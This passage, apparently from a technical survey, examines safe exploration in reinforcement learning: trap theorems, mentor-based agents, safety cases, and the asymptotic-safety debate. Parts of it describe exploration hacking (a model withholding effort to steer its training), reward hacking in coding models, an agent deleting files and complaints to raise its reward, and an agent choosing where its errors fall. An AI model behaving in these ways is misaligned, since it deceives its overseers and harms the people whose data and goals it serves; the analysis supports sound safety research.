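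Yu and Heidt's base algorithm is given the transition graph in advance, meaning which states can follow each action in each state, but not the probabilities or the rewards. The graph is valuable because it shows which steps are irreversible. The algorithm uses it to divide the MDP into regions within which the agent can move freely, plus states that the agent must eventually leave for good. It then learns the best long-run average reward within each region and determines whether the agent should stay there or leave for a better one. They prove that with probability 1 the algorithm finds a policy with the best possible long-run average reward after finitely many steps, but they give no bound on how many.

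The algorithm was tested on 100 randomly generated MDPs with between 20 and 147 states. After 750,000 rounds of updates, the policy reached the best long-run average reward, within a small tolerance, from about 96% of starting states on average. But in one MDP, the policy collected an average total reward of about −1,380 before it settled into the set of states where it stayed. To leave a region, the algorithm takes the quickest way out and ignores the rewards along the route. In this MDP, that route passed through several states with rewards between −8 and −5 per step, although other routes through the same regions offered up to +10.

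This is not an error by the algorithm's own standard, because a loss of 1,380 spread over a million steps is about 0.0014 per step, and the loss per step falls to zero in the limit. But the loss matters a great deal to an owner whose robot makes the journey once. Yu and Heidt describe two extensions that also account for rewards along the way. Both came close to the benchmark for early rewards in nearly all the MDPs, but they missed the best long-run average slightly more often.

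The experiments measure the policies the algorithm produced, not what a robot would have lost while learning them. The algorithm sampled the actions in turn, including those in states a real robot could never revisit. Yu and Heidt say that an agent could in principle discover the transition graph by exploring. But in a multichain MDP, some of that exploration would be irreversible.

### Lapses late in a run

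Agents can also lose reward long after they have found an optimal policy, because they have to keep checking the alternatives. Under the doubling rule, the regret of exploration (the expected loss over the T steps after a late check begins) grows in proportion to T. Boone and Gaujal's proof covers UCRL2 and most of its successors. It also extends to learners that wait for a visit count to rise by any amount that grows without limit.

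Suppose that by step one million a learner has taken some inferior action 200 times. Under the doubling rule, it may take that action 200 more times before it reconsiders. Boone and Gaujal instead end the episode when the count has grown by a fraction f(t), which shrinks towards zero as the step number t increases. In several of their experiments f(t) was √(log t / t), which is about 0.0037 at step one million. The learner then reconsiders after one more try, because that takes the count past the threshold of 200.74.

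Frequent reconsideration works because a learner finds out much more from a few tries of a rarely used action than from a few more tries of a common one. An optimistic learner adds a bonus of roughly √(log t / n) to its estimate for an action it has taken n times. At step one million, ten more tries reduce the bonus from 0.53 to 0.48 if n was 50, but by only about 0.00000005 if n was 500,000. The forecast for a bad policy drops quickly once the learner starts to follow it, while the forecast for the good policy hardly moves. Under the doubling rule, the learner doesn't act on this information until much later.

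If f(t) shrinks faster than 1/log t, the regret of exploration grows only logarithmically with T. For a fixed MDP, the bound on total regret rises from order log T to order log T · log log T. The theorem applies to MDPs in which every action can lead to every state. It also covers other communicating MDPs if the learner knows beforehand which transitions are possible, much as in Yu and Heidt's work.

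To test the theorem, Boone and Gaujal ran three algorithms for a million steps on a three-state version of RiverSwim, a standard benchmark that is hard to learn. From step 100,000 onwards, they estimated the expected loss over a period following each time the learner resumed exploring, and took the largest. This loss grew linearly with the length of the period for all three algorithms under the doubling rule, but more slowly under the new rule.

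The new rule makes lapses short on average, but Boone and Gaujal note that long ones remain possible. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 in a lapse adds only 10 to the expected loss. The theorem is also a limit result, so it doesn't specify the step at which lapses become short.

### Reversible mistakes that act as traps

For an agent with 500 steps left, a mistake that takes 1,000 steps to repair is as final as a trap. Worst-case bounds account for such mistakes crudely, because they depend on the diameter, which reflects the slowest recovery in the MDP. Suppose an agent can get between any two of 100 states in 10 steps on average, with 4 actions to choose from. UCRL2's bound then guarantees an average loss below 0.1 after about 1.5 × 10¹³ steps. If one of those actions can break a machine that takes 1,000 steps to repair, the guarantee requires about 2 × 10¹⁷ steps, even if no sensible policy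 would take that action.

Optimism makes this worse in practice, since UCRL2 favours untried actions regardless of how long their effects might last. A more careful agent would be optimistic only where it can resolve its uncertainty without losing much reward, and pessimistic where a wrong guess would take a long time to undo. It could start with actions it knows to be safe and expand from there in stages. A bound for such an agent might depend on how common serious mistakes are near the optimal course, rather than on the worst mistake anywhere.

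With discounting, an agent can satisfy Kim and Lee's condition without ever making a slow repair. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step and takes 230 steps to repair, during which it earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the optimal value when the machine is broken is 0.99²³⁰, or about 0.099. An agent that never repairs it has a value of 0, which is always within 0.1 of the optimal value. The agent therefore satisfies the condition with a tolerance of 0.1 while losing 1 per step forever.

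### Discounting and the far future

Discounting also makes performance in the limit count for almost nothing in the agent's initial objective. With a discount factor of 0.99, all rewards after the first billion steps have a combined weight of about 10^(−4,364,805) at step 1, and a limit guarantee may not constrain the agent's behavior during those first billion steps.

Adding up an agent's discounted shortfalls doesn't resolve the conflict. Jaksch and colleagues point out that the total counts the shortfall at every step equally, contrary to the idea of discounting. It also compares the agent only with the best it could do from the states it visits. With a discount factor of 0, an agent that always takes the largest immediate reward has a total shortfall of zero, even if it never reaches the states with the best rewards.

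A designer can avoid discounting by using the long-run average reward, but this average gives no weight to any finite period, so a policy that first loses 1,380 can count as optimal.

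## Replacing self-directed exploration with a mentor

An agent that tries everything will eventually try any fatal action, but one that stops exploring may never find out that it could do better. The work below avoids this dilemma by leaving exploration to a mentor, a person or trusted system that the agent can ask to choose or demonstrate an action. The agent usually aims only to do as well as the mentor, rather than to behave optimally. It could achieve that by deferring at every step, but then it would never improve on the mentor and would take up all of the mentor's time. The useful guarantees therefore also limit how often the agent asks.

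### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee in response to their own result that asymptotically optimal agents try everything. Mentee has beliefs about which computable environment it is in and which policy the mentor follows. The prior for each must have finite entropy and give the truth positive weight. Mentee updates its beliefs about the environment at every step, but its beliefs about the mentor only when the mentor acts.

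Like Inq, Mentee explores more when it expects to learn more, but here the gain is what it would learn by handing control to the mentor. For every length m = 1, 2, 3, … and every starting point k = 0, 1, …, m − 1 steps ago, it calculates how much information it could expect to gain from m steps of the mentor's actions. It then defers with probability equal to

the sum over all m and k of 1/(m²(m+1)) × min{ 1, (η/m) × expected information gain },

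where η is a constant that the designer chooses. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. If every expected gain is 0.01 bits and η = 1, the sum is about 0.0064, so Mentee defers about once in 155 steps.

Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems about Mentee, both of which require a bounded horizon and hold with probability 1:

- The probability of deferring goes to zero.
- lim inf (Mentee's value − the mentor's value) ≥ 0, where both values start from Mentee's current history.

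The first theorem holds because an agent with a finite-entropy prior has only a finite amount to learn, which is also why Inq's exploration fades.

The second theorem follows from the accuracy of Mentee's forecasts. When the mentor has almost nothing left to teach, Mentee can accurately predict the value of following the mentor. Its forecasts for its own policy also converge to the truth, as they do for any Bayesian agent. Suppose both forecasts are within 0.01 of the true values. Mentee follows the plan with the highest forecast, so the true value of that plan is at most 0.02 below the mentor's.

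The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, and Mentee may outperform it. Cohen and colleagues suggest using a pilot as the mentor for flying, a surgeon for surgery, or an existing agent that is known to be safe but doesn't perform especially well.

### What Mentee's theorems leave unprotected

Cohen and colleagues say that only Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee can still make a fatal mistake while exploiting if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

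The mentor may never press the untried button described earlier, which either brings a reward of 1 at every step or destroys the agent. In that case, after enough deferrals, Mentee has learned nearly everything it can from the mentor's behaviour but has no new information about the button. If its prior gives the good outcome a probability of 0.51, Mentee will press the button when it next exploits, as any Bayes-optimal agent would.

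Mentee learns that the mentor avoids the button but does not infer from this that the button is dangerous, because its beliefs about the mentor's policy are independent of its beliefs about the environment.

Neither theorem rules out this outcome, because the comparison with the mentor ignores past damage, just as asymptotic optimality does.

### The gridworld experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee in 10-by-10 grids with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and was at least five moves from the start. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap received −30 at every step from then on, so each step there cancelled the average reward from 40 steps at a dispenser. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

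All the agents planned six steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.99 and 1,200 search samples. Mentee also had to learn the mentor's policy. It assumed that in each cell the mentor chose at random from some non-empty set of the four directions, which gives 15¹⁰⁰ possible policies.

Mentee earned more reward on average over 20 runs than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor. The three asymptotically optimal or nearly optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points. The runs all came from a single random seed, but several other seeds gave similar results.

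The mentor was easy to beat because it ignored the dispensers. The large penalty also helped Mentee while it was exploiting. Its prior gave an unseen cell a one-in-four chance of being a trap, so the expected immediate reward for stepping into one was about −7. A Bayes-optimal agent with those beliefs has a strong reason to avoid unseen cells even without a mentor, though it might then never find a dispenser. Cohen and colleagues did not compare Mentee with such an agent. The experiment therefore shows that a mentor can replace dangerous exploration, but it hardly tests whether Mentee is safe when a fatal action looks best under its own beliefs.

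Deferring to the mentor also had a disadvantage for Mentee. Its probability of deferring fell slowly, and it took a while to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

### Adding pessimism

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent cautious when it exploits, too. The designer chooses a degree of pessimism β, such as 0.95. At each step, the agent takes its most probable hypotheses in order until their total probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across these hypotheses.

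With the beliefs above, this agent does not press the button, because it considers the hypothesis that pressing it is fatal, which has a weight of 0.49. If that weight were only 0.01, the agent would ignore the hypothesis and press the button unless the designer had set β to at least 0.99.

To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one environment and one possible mentor policy at random from its beliefs. It defers if that policy's value in that environment exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. It also defers if its worst-case value is zero. In the limit, the agent's value is at least the mentor's from the same history, and its probability of deferring goes to zero.

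The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened and that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own action is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. The number c compares that weight with the weight of a "twin" environment, which is identical until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. As long as E hasn't happened, the twin predicts everything as well as the true environment does, so the ratio of their weights never changes. If β is high enough to keep the twin among the hypotheses considered, any plan that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The same kind of punishing environment that traps AIXI in a dogma here protects the agent from a catastrophe.

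This bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, and the designer doesn't need to be able to describe E. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If w = 0.001 and c = 0.01, limiting the risk to 1% requires a β of at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor choose the actions for an initial period can raise the weight of the true environment.

The agent is equally reluctant to cause good events that have never happened. But it can outperform the mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1/2, the agent learns to choose the reward of 1 more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter have a tractable algorithm only for very simple sets of hypotheses.

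### Delegative reinforcement learning

Mentee and the pessimistic agent only have to match the mentor from the situation they have already reached. Kosoy proves a bound on regret from the start, so the agent's loss from entering a trap counts in full. But the bound covers a much smaller class of environments, consisting of finitely many MDPs, each with finitely many states and actions.

Kosoy calls the mentor an advisor, and requires it to be "ε-sane" in every state:

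- It never takes an action that reduces the best value obtainable in the long run.
- It takes some long-term optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

An advisor can be sane and still perform badly. In a bandit, no action does lasting damage, so even an advisor that picks arms at random is sane. Suppose a task requires 30 correct actions in a row and the advisor chooses each one with a probability just above 1%. It would complete the task about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts, but it meets the second condition with ε = 0.01, and the agent can learn to take the right action every time. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains that an earlier version of the theory made the much stronger assumption that the optimal action is the advisor's most likely choice.

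Each hypothesis describes both an MDP and the advisor's policy in it. The algorithm is a cautious form of Thompson sampling.

1. The agent draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and plans to follow its optimal policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in the current state according to every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent acts. If not, it delegates the step to the advisor.
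3. It updates its beliefs and permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold.
4. If it discards the hypothesis it is following, it takes only actions that pass the check in step 2 until the period ends, and delegates if there are none.

Unlike Mentee, the agent treats the advisor's behaviour as evidence of safety. An action that a sane advisor might take cannot lead into a trap, so an action that passes the check is safe unless the agent has discarded the true hypothesis. The agent can also infer from other states what the advisor would do in the current one, as long as its remaining hypotheses agree. Cohen and colleagues describe the algorithm too narrowly when they say it takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor do so there.

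The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so it learns something each time. If the threshold for discarding hypotheses and ε are both 0.01, and there are 10 equally likely hypotheses, the expected number of delegations is on the order of ln(10)/(0.01 × 0.01), or about 23,000. This number doesn't grow with the length of the run.

Kosoy measures regret as the difference between the best discounted value from the starting state and the agent's own, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With N hypotheses, A actions and suitable settings, the regret under every hypothesis is at most a constant times

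[ N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1) · (1 − γ) ]^(1/4),

where γ is the discount factor and τ measures how much a non-fatal mistake can cost. As γ approaches 1, the agent looks further ahead and its regret goes to zero.

Because of the fourth root, the bound shrinks slowly as 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead the agent looks, grows. With N = 10, A = 4, ε = 0.01 and τ = 10, and leaving out the unspecified constant, the bound falls to 0.1 only when 1/(1 − γ) reaches about 2.6 × 10¹³ steps. A second bound, again without the constant, then limits the probability of more than 44 million delegations to about 0.2. Over that period, 44 million delegations would be about one request for help every 600,000 steps.

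The algorithm also requires the discount factor in advance. A designer who later wants the agent to plan further ahead must change the algorithm's settings.

Two extensions that Kosoy left out of the paper address other dangers. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *New paper* (2019), given certain assumptions, the agent can avoid corruption of its reward signal or of the advice it receives. The protection from traps also covers harmful changes to the agent's own program. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* allows the advisor to lose some long-term value in states where a catastrophe is approaching. Under some conditions, the agent then prevents the catastrophe with probability close to 1, even though the advisor alone would fail.

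### Local generalisation

A robot with a camera practically never sees the same image twice, so a theory that assumes a short list of MDPs with finitely many states doesn't fit it well. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* allows infinitely many states, represented as points in n-dimensional space, and any pattern of traps. The agent starts with no data about the environment, never observes its rewards and learns only by asking the mentor. Its regret after T steps is

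the mentor's expected total reward − the agent's expected total reward,

with both starting from the same distribution of states.

The agent has to apply what the mentor showed it in one state to similar states. The assumption that allows this is called local generalisation. Let s and s′ be two states, and compare the mentor's own action in s with the action the mentor would take in s′, but carried out in s. The two resulting distributions over next states may differ by at most

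L × (the distance between s and s′).

The difference here is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of states. If L = 2 and the states are 0.01 apart, using the mentor's action from s′ changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.02.

The assumption depends on how the designer represents the states. The paper's example is a pair of X-rays, one with a 3 mm spot and one with a 3.1 mm spot. The cancer risk is probably similar, but if it isn't, a good representation should place the two images far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must accurately measure how far the current state is from earlier ones.

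This requirement is stronger than the X-ray example suggests. Suppose a mentor drives a delivery robot toward some stairs and turns it around 30 cm from them, although driving forward one more step from 29 cm would be safe. Driving forward and turning lead to different positions, and if those positions are certain, the total variation distance between the outcomes is 1. The states at 29 and 31 cm are only 2 cm apart, so L must be at least 50 per metre. Pairs of states closer to the turning point, on either side of it, require a larger L, and if they can be arbitrarily close, no finite L is enough. The assumption holds only if the outcomes of the two actions become almost indistinguishable near the turning point, or if the representation separates the states on either side of it.

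### Three reductions

The proof turns an algorithm for an easy problem into one for a harder problem, three times over.

1. **From constant feedback to occasional feedback.** Start with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and learns the right answer after every prediction. Now ask the mentor only k times in T steps on average, at random, and let the algorithm learn only from those answers. The bound on its expected number of mistakes grows by a factor of T/k.
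2. **From predicting the mentor to avoiding catastrophe.** Before acting on a prediction, the agent looks for an earlier state within a distance ε where it asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If there is none, it asks for help and does what the mentor shows it. If there is one, the agent follows the prediction. By local generalisation, even a wrong prediction then adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe.
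3. **From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** An agent whose total added risk is at most R, whatever counts as a catastrophe, has regret of at most (T + 1) × R in the MDP.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, introduced the problem in the middle of this chain. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe then, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. They show that in general the agent must either keep asking the mentor for help at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The agent can avoid both if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn.

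The third reduction works because the agent never observes its payoffs. It behaves the same way whatever they are, so the bound on added risk holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation. In particular, "catastrophe" can mean ending up in any chosen set of states more often or less often than the mentor would. The agent's distribution over states must therefore stay close to the mentor's, and so must its reward.

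The choice of k and ε balances mistakes against questions. The proof uses

k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)).

Suppose n = 1, L = 1 and the original prediction algorithm never makes more than 20 mistakes. In a million steps, the agent asks about 31,600 random questions and makes at most about 630 wrong predictions on average. Each wrong prediction adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so the total added risk is at most 0.63, which is too high to be reassuring. In 10¹² steps, the agent makes at most 20,000 wrong predictions on average, but each adds at most 0.000001, so the total added risk is at most 0.02. The regret is then at most about 0.02 per step. The designer has to choose T in advance, though standard techniques can remove this requirement.

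The final theorem of *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* states that both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from a logarithm in the regret bound and factors that don't depend on T. Both therefore become a vanishing fraction of T. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that meets one of two conditions. Either even an adversary choosing the states could force only a limited number of wrong predictions (a finite Littlestone dimension), or the class has a finite VC dimension and the next state is never too predictable. The VC dimension is the largest number of states on which the class can produce every possible pattern of choices between two actions.

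### The cost of dimension

Dividing the regret bound by T gives an average loss of T^(−1/(2n+2)). Setting this equal to 0.1 gives T = 10^(2n+2). The table leaves out the logarithm and the constants.

| Dimensions n | Regret grows as | Steps for an average loss of 0.1 | Steps for an average loss of 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| 5 | T^(11/12) | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |
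| 10 | T^(21/22) | 10²² | 10⁴⁴ |

At one step per second, 10²² steps take about 300 trillion years. The same exponent governs the number of questions, so with ten dimensions the agent may still be asking the mentor on about one step in ten at the end of that time. Including the logarithm, with all other factors set to 1, raises the wait for an average loss of 0.1 from 10⁴ to about 2 × 10⁹ steps for n = 1, and from 10²² to more than 10⁷⁰ steps for n = 10.

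The exponent comes from covering the space of states with examples. A line of length 1 needs about 100 examples if every point must be within about 0.01 of one, but a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 needs something like 10²⁰ for the same coverage. The paper notes that an earlier bound by Ortner and Ryabko, for infinite-state MDPs where every error is recoverable, has exactly the same exponent, so permanent mistakes are not its only source.

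These are upper bounds, and an agent that visits only a small part of the space may do much better. Giving it a collection of examples at the start would also help. But the algorithm isn't practical yet, because it has to keep a weight for every policy in a very large set and relies on a perfect test for unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

### What each agent asks of its mentor

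| Agent | Environment | The mentor must | The agent achieves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentee | Any computable environment; bounded horizon | Explore safely | At least the mentor's value from its current history, in the limit |
| Pessimistic agent | Any in a countable class; rewards received stay above some positive minimum | Not be the first to cause the event | The same, and probably never causes an unprecedented event by its own action |
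| Delegative reinforcement learning | One of finitely many finite MDPs | Avoid every trap and sometimes act optimally | Nearly optimal value from the start, for a discount factor close to 1 |
| Asking for help with local generalisation | MDP with states in n dimensions | Follow a fixed policy from a learnable class | Nearly the mentor's total reward from the start |

Only Kosoy's agent is guaranteed to approach the optimum when its mentor is mediocre. This guarantee is possible because the designer knows that the mentor is sane under every hypothesis. The agent that relies on local generalisation cannot learn to beat its mentor on purpose, because it never observes a reward.

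### When the mentor makes mistakes

Suppose a mentor makes a fatal mistake in one in every thousand steps it controls. If Mentee defers with probability 1/t at step t, the mentor adds a risk of only about 1.4% over the first million steps, but destruction is certain in the long run, as it is with random exploration on this schedule. Under Mentee's theorem, the probability of deferring goes to zero, but the number of deferrals need not be finite.

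Kosoy's agent could regularly repeat a mistake that the advisor makes only rarely, because it considers an action safe if there is any chance the advisor would take it. If an action looks best under a false hypothesis, and the advisor takes it by mistake once in a thousand visits to a state, the agent may take it on every visit. The first condition for a sane advisor rules out such mistakes completely, which is a demanding assumption to make about a human.

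The theorem about the pessimistic agent covers an event only until it first happens, so if the mentor causes it once and the agent survives, the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing it again. The agent that relies on local generalisation is measured against the mentor, so if the mentor crashes in 5% of runs, the agent can crash about as often without any regret.

A mentor who cannot recognise danger is less of a problem than one who makes mistakes. These agents rely on what the mentor would do, not on the mentor's judgement of a plan, and a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions just because it is complicated and unfamiliar. Cohen and colleagues consider this an advantage over schemes in which a supervisor watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions. They agree that blocking is better if the supervisor can spot the danger in time, because it interferes less with a successful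 agent.

An agent that asks for a demonstration may hand over control in a situation that the mentor would never have got into. A backup driver may be excellent on an ordinary road but helpless when the car hands over control half a second before a crash. Kosoy's definition requires the advisor to be sane in every state, including those it would normally avoid. The regret bound based on local generalisation deals with this better because it counts a late handover against the agent, so the agent has to stay close to where the mentor would have been.

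All four designs need an available mentor. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study what an agent can do without one in a contextual bandit, where the agent sees a description of the situation before choosing between two actions. Rewards are unbounded, so a single choice can do more damage than any number of good choices can repair, and the agent protects itself by abstaining. This removes the need for a mentor, but it assumes that the agent can safely decline to act, which a surgical robot in the middle of an operation cannot do.

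## Judging what a limit guarantee contributes to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) notes that several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases or similar documents for future models. In *Safety cases at AISI*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says it expects safety cases to combine test results, conceptual and mathematical arguments, failed attempts to break the safety measures, and evidence about the company and the setting. A limit guarantee can supply one of the mathematical arguments. Anyone given such a theorem as evidence has to work out which claim it supports, and can start with five questions.

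1. Does the theorem compare the agent with the best policy from the start, or from where the agent now stands? In the second case, an agent that has already done permanent damage can count as optimal.
2. Does the environment class include the place where the agent will work? If not, the theorem doesn't apply there. If the class includes it only because it includes every computable environment, the agent may have to try every dangerous action.
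3. Does the running system satisfy the theorem's conditions, or does it only resemble the algorithm? The proof doesn't cover a lookalike.
4. Does the reward express what people want, and can the agent tamper with it? An agent that is optimal for a flawed reward is optimal at the wrong thing.
5. How much harm can the errors that the theorem allows do? A tiny error rate can still include a disaster.

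### A worked case: an agent that can delete files

Suppose a company wants an agent to keep its file servers from filling up. The agent takes one action per second and can move, compress or delete files. Its reward rises with free disk space and falls when employees complain. The vendor's safety case rests on a proof that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

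In its first week, the agent deletes the only copy of the customer database. The best policy would have earned 0.9 per step with the database intact, but complaints now limit every policy to 0.3. If the agent earns 0.3, it matches the best policy still available and satisfies the guarantee, although it earns 0.6 less per step forever than it could have with the database. The guarantee therefore doesn't support the claim that the agent will spare valuable data, and by the trap theorem it counts against that claim.

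The vendor could offer UCRL2 instead, because its regret bound counts losses from the start. But that bound requires a communicating MDP, in which every state can be reached from every other, and nobody can restore a deleted file that has no backup. The company can make the servers fit the assumption by saving a copy of every file before deletion, keeping it for 30 days and denying the agent access to it. Anyone who notices within 30 days that a file is missing can then get it back. An accountant who opens the tax records once a year would still notice too late, so the company has to keep those copies for longer or bar the agent from that folder. These precautions would protect the files equally well from an agent with no performance guarantee.

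The third question is harder for the vendor to answer. UCRL2 counts how often it has taken each action in each state. If the state records which of a million files are present, there are 2^1,000,000 states, so the vendor instead runs a neural network that favours unfamiliar actions. This imitates UCRL2's optimism, but the proof depends on the counts. Kim and Lee's model-free agent is closer to practice, but their theorem requires constant random exploration. At a rate of 0.0001, the file agent would take eight or nine random actions a day, some of them deletions. A sensible operator would switch off the random exploration before connecting the agent to live files, and the theorem would no longer apply.

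Now suppose that honest work earns at most 0.8 per step, but the agent also has access to the server that stores the complaints and could earn 1 per step by deleting all the files and complaints. An agent that leaves the complaints alone then has a gap of at least 0.2, so it isn't asymptotically optimal, and the guarantee excludes the agent the company wants. Better exploration makes the problem worse, because an agent that explores poorly might never discover that deleting everything earns more. Buhl and colleagues likewise say of their own proposal that more exploration doesn't necessarily lead to better outcomes if the reward function is bad.

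Flawed rewards are common in practice. According to UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended, is well documented in frontier models that write code. When a task can't be checked automatically, developers often use a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human judgement, and a capable model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers repair the flaws they notice, but UK AISI warns that this probably leaves the less noticeable ones in place.

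The fifth question matters even if the reward is right. Suppose the vendor proves that at most one deletion in 1,000 is wrong. At 10,000 deletions a day, that allows ten wrong deletions daily. If 100 of the company's ten million files are irreplaceable and the errors are random, the agent destroys an irreplaceable file about once in 27 years. If the agent chooses which errors to make, it can destroy ten irreplaceable files on the first day. UK AISI's research agenda notes that standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random, whereas the worst case for safety is an advanced model that controls where they occur.

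Two claims in the safety case still hold. The first is that if the company runs the algorithm from the proof on a test copy of the servers that it restores every night, the agent's average loss there, as measured by the reward, will shrink towards zero. The second is that the company can reverse a wrong deletion on the live servers if someone notices it before the saved copy expires. The ability to reverse deletions is what protects the files, and it depends on access controls rather than on learning theory.

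### The dispute over "asymptotic safety"

Michael Cohen, the trap theorem's first author, had shown under a few assumptions that an agent was asymptotically "benign" with probability 1, but wanted one that was safe for its whole lifetime. *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* (2019) argues that lifetime safety cannot be guaranteed with probability 1, even for an agent that learns human values correctly.

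Such an agent learns what people want from its observations, so some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in a computer's memory and could by chance produce exactly that sequence. The agent could still be safe in the limit, because the share of flipped bits settles over time at its true, tiny rate, and a competent learner can allow for that. Cohen is willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays, but asks whether designers can aim for anything stronger than safety in the limit.

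The risk is small. If 1,000 particular bits have to flip, each independently with probability 10^(−10), the chance is 10^(−10,000). Any finite number of bits, each with a positive chance of flipping independently, have a positive chance of all flipping together. One commenter objected that a possible event can have probability zero, as when someone picks a random number between 0 and 1 and gets exactly 1, but that doesn't apply to a finite number of bits. The same commenter pointed out that an agent with more data would need more false evidence to change its conclusions, which makes the risk smaller still, but not zero.

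Another commenter proposed aiming for a PAC-type bound, under which the agent is within ε of optimal by time T with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ shrinks as T grows. The commenter thought such bounds were probably available in MDPs, though probably not in general environments. Another reply pointed to delegative reinforcement learning, whose guarantee is already more than asymptotic.

The commenter who proposed PAC bounds also objected to the post's title, arguing that the post shows only that nobody yet has a concrete result for value learning beyond asymptotic safety, not that value learning is only asymptotically safe. Some of the confusion came from Cohen's original wording, that the agent is "not safe for its entire lifetime with probability 1", which could mean either that the agent is certain to become unsafe or that its safety isn't certain. Cohen meant the second and edited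 the sentence.

The PAC proposal is closer to what an engineer needs. Suppose one agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming permanently harmful, while another is certain to cause a catastrophe in its first year and be harmless afterwards. Only the second is asymptotically safe with probability 1, but anyone would prefer the first. An asymptotically safe agent can therefore be far more dangerous over its lifetime than one that lacks the guarantee. A PAC bound on the agent's shortfall isn't enough either, because in a run without resets it usually counts entering a trap as a single mistake. The bound has to limit the probability of catastrophe over the agent's lifetime, as Cohen and Hutter's bound for their pessimistic agent does.

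### How far the theory describes present systems

*From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter co-wrote, describes a significant gap between the theory of AIXI and today's practice. It also says it is an open question how far reinforcement-learning fine-tuning teaches models to make decisions in the theory's sense.

A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* is more optimistic, arguing that any reasonable reinforcement-learning algorithm, including those that train deep neural networks, must have vanishing regret when averaged over some natural prior. But nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or how fast the regret vanishes. An engineer therefore can't tell how much weight the prior gives to the environment where the system will run, or when the regret will be small.

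Where the trap results apply depends on whether the system is in training, running with fixed weights or learning in use.

Developers usually train large language models by reinforcement learning in short, repeatable episodes. For example, the model tries to repair a program inside an isolated copy of a computer, and automatic tests score the result. The developers use the scores to adjust the model's weights, then discard the copy. If the model destroys a database in the copy, the mistake spoils only that episode. The trap theorem is therefore no obstacle to this kind of training, as long as the model can't affect anything outside the copy.

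The weights do carry over from one episode to the next, which gives a capable model a reason to avoid exploring. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids strategies that would earn high reward, so that training won't reinforce them. UCRL2 and Inq can't do this because their exploration rules are part of the algorithm. A language model explores through its own choice of outputs, so its reward may stop rising even though the model could do much better.

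Buhl and colleagues face this problem in their proposal to train models by debate, in which two models argue about an answer and a judge rewards the winner. They require evidence that neither model is forgoing high reward, and call this an exploration guarantee. One idea is to hold one debater fixed and train its opponent further to beat it. If the fixed debater's reward hardly drops, it probably wasn't holding back good arguments. They say nobody currently knows how to obtain a robust exploration guarantee.

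Developers usually fix a model's weights after training, but the model can still adapt because it takes its recent history as input before each action. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about the theory, in which a policy is a single fixed function of the history but can behave quite differently as the history grows.

However, a model that reads only a limited stretch of history can't be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Suppose the correct action is "left" at steps that are powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and "right" at all others, with a reward of 1 for each correct action and no other feedback. An agent that sees only its last 100 steps, and has chosen correctly in all of them, sees the same thing just before step 1,024 as just before step 1,000. It must choose "left" with the same probability at both, so at one of them it has at least an even chance of being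 wrong. The problem recurs at every later power of two. An agent that keeps notes in files can avoid it, but that alone doesn't make the agent optimal.

The trap theorem doesn't apply to a model without the guarantee, but such a model may still delete a database by mistake in a situation unlike its training.

The trap results matter most for agents that keep learning after deployment. *From AGI to ASI* says today's models are weak at continual learning, but Buhl and colleagues would use it as a safety measure. They describe a research agent that works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends back a report. The developers then reset the data centre. A debate evaluates every action, and the developers regularly retrain the agent on the results so that its behaviour doesn't drift from what it learned in training.

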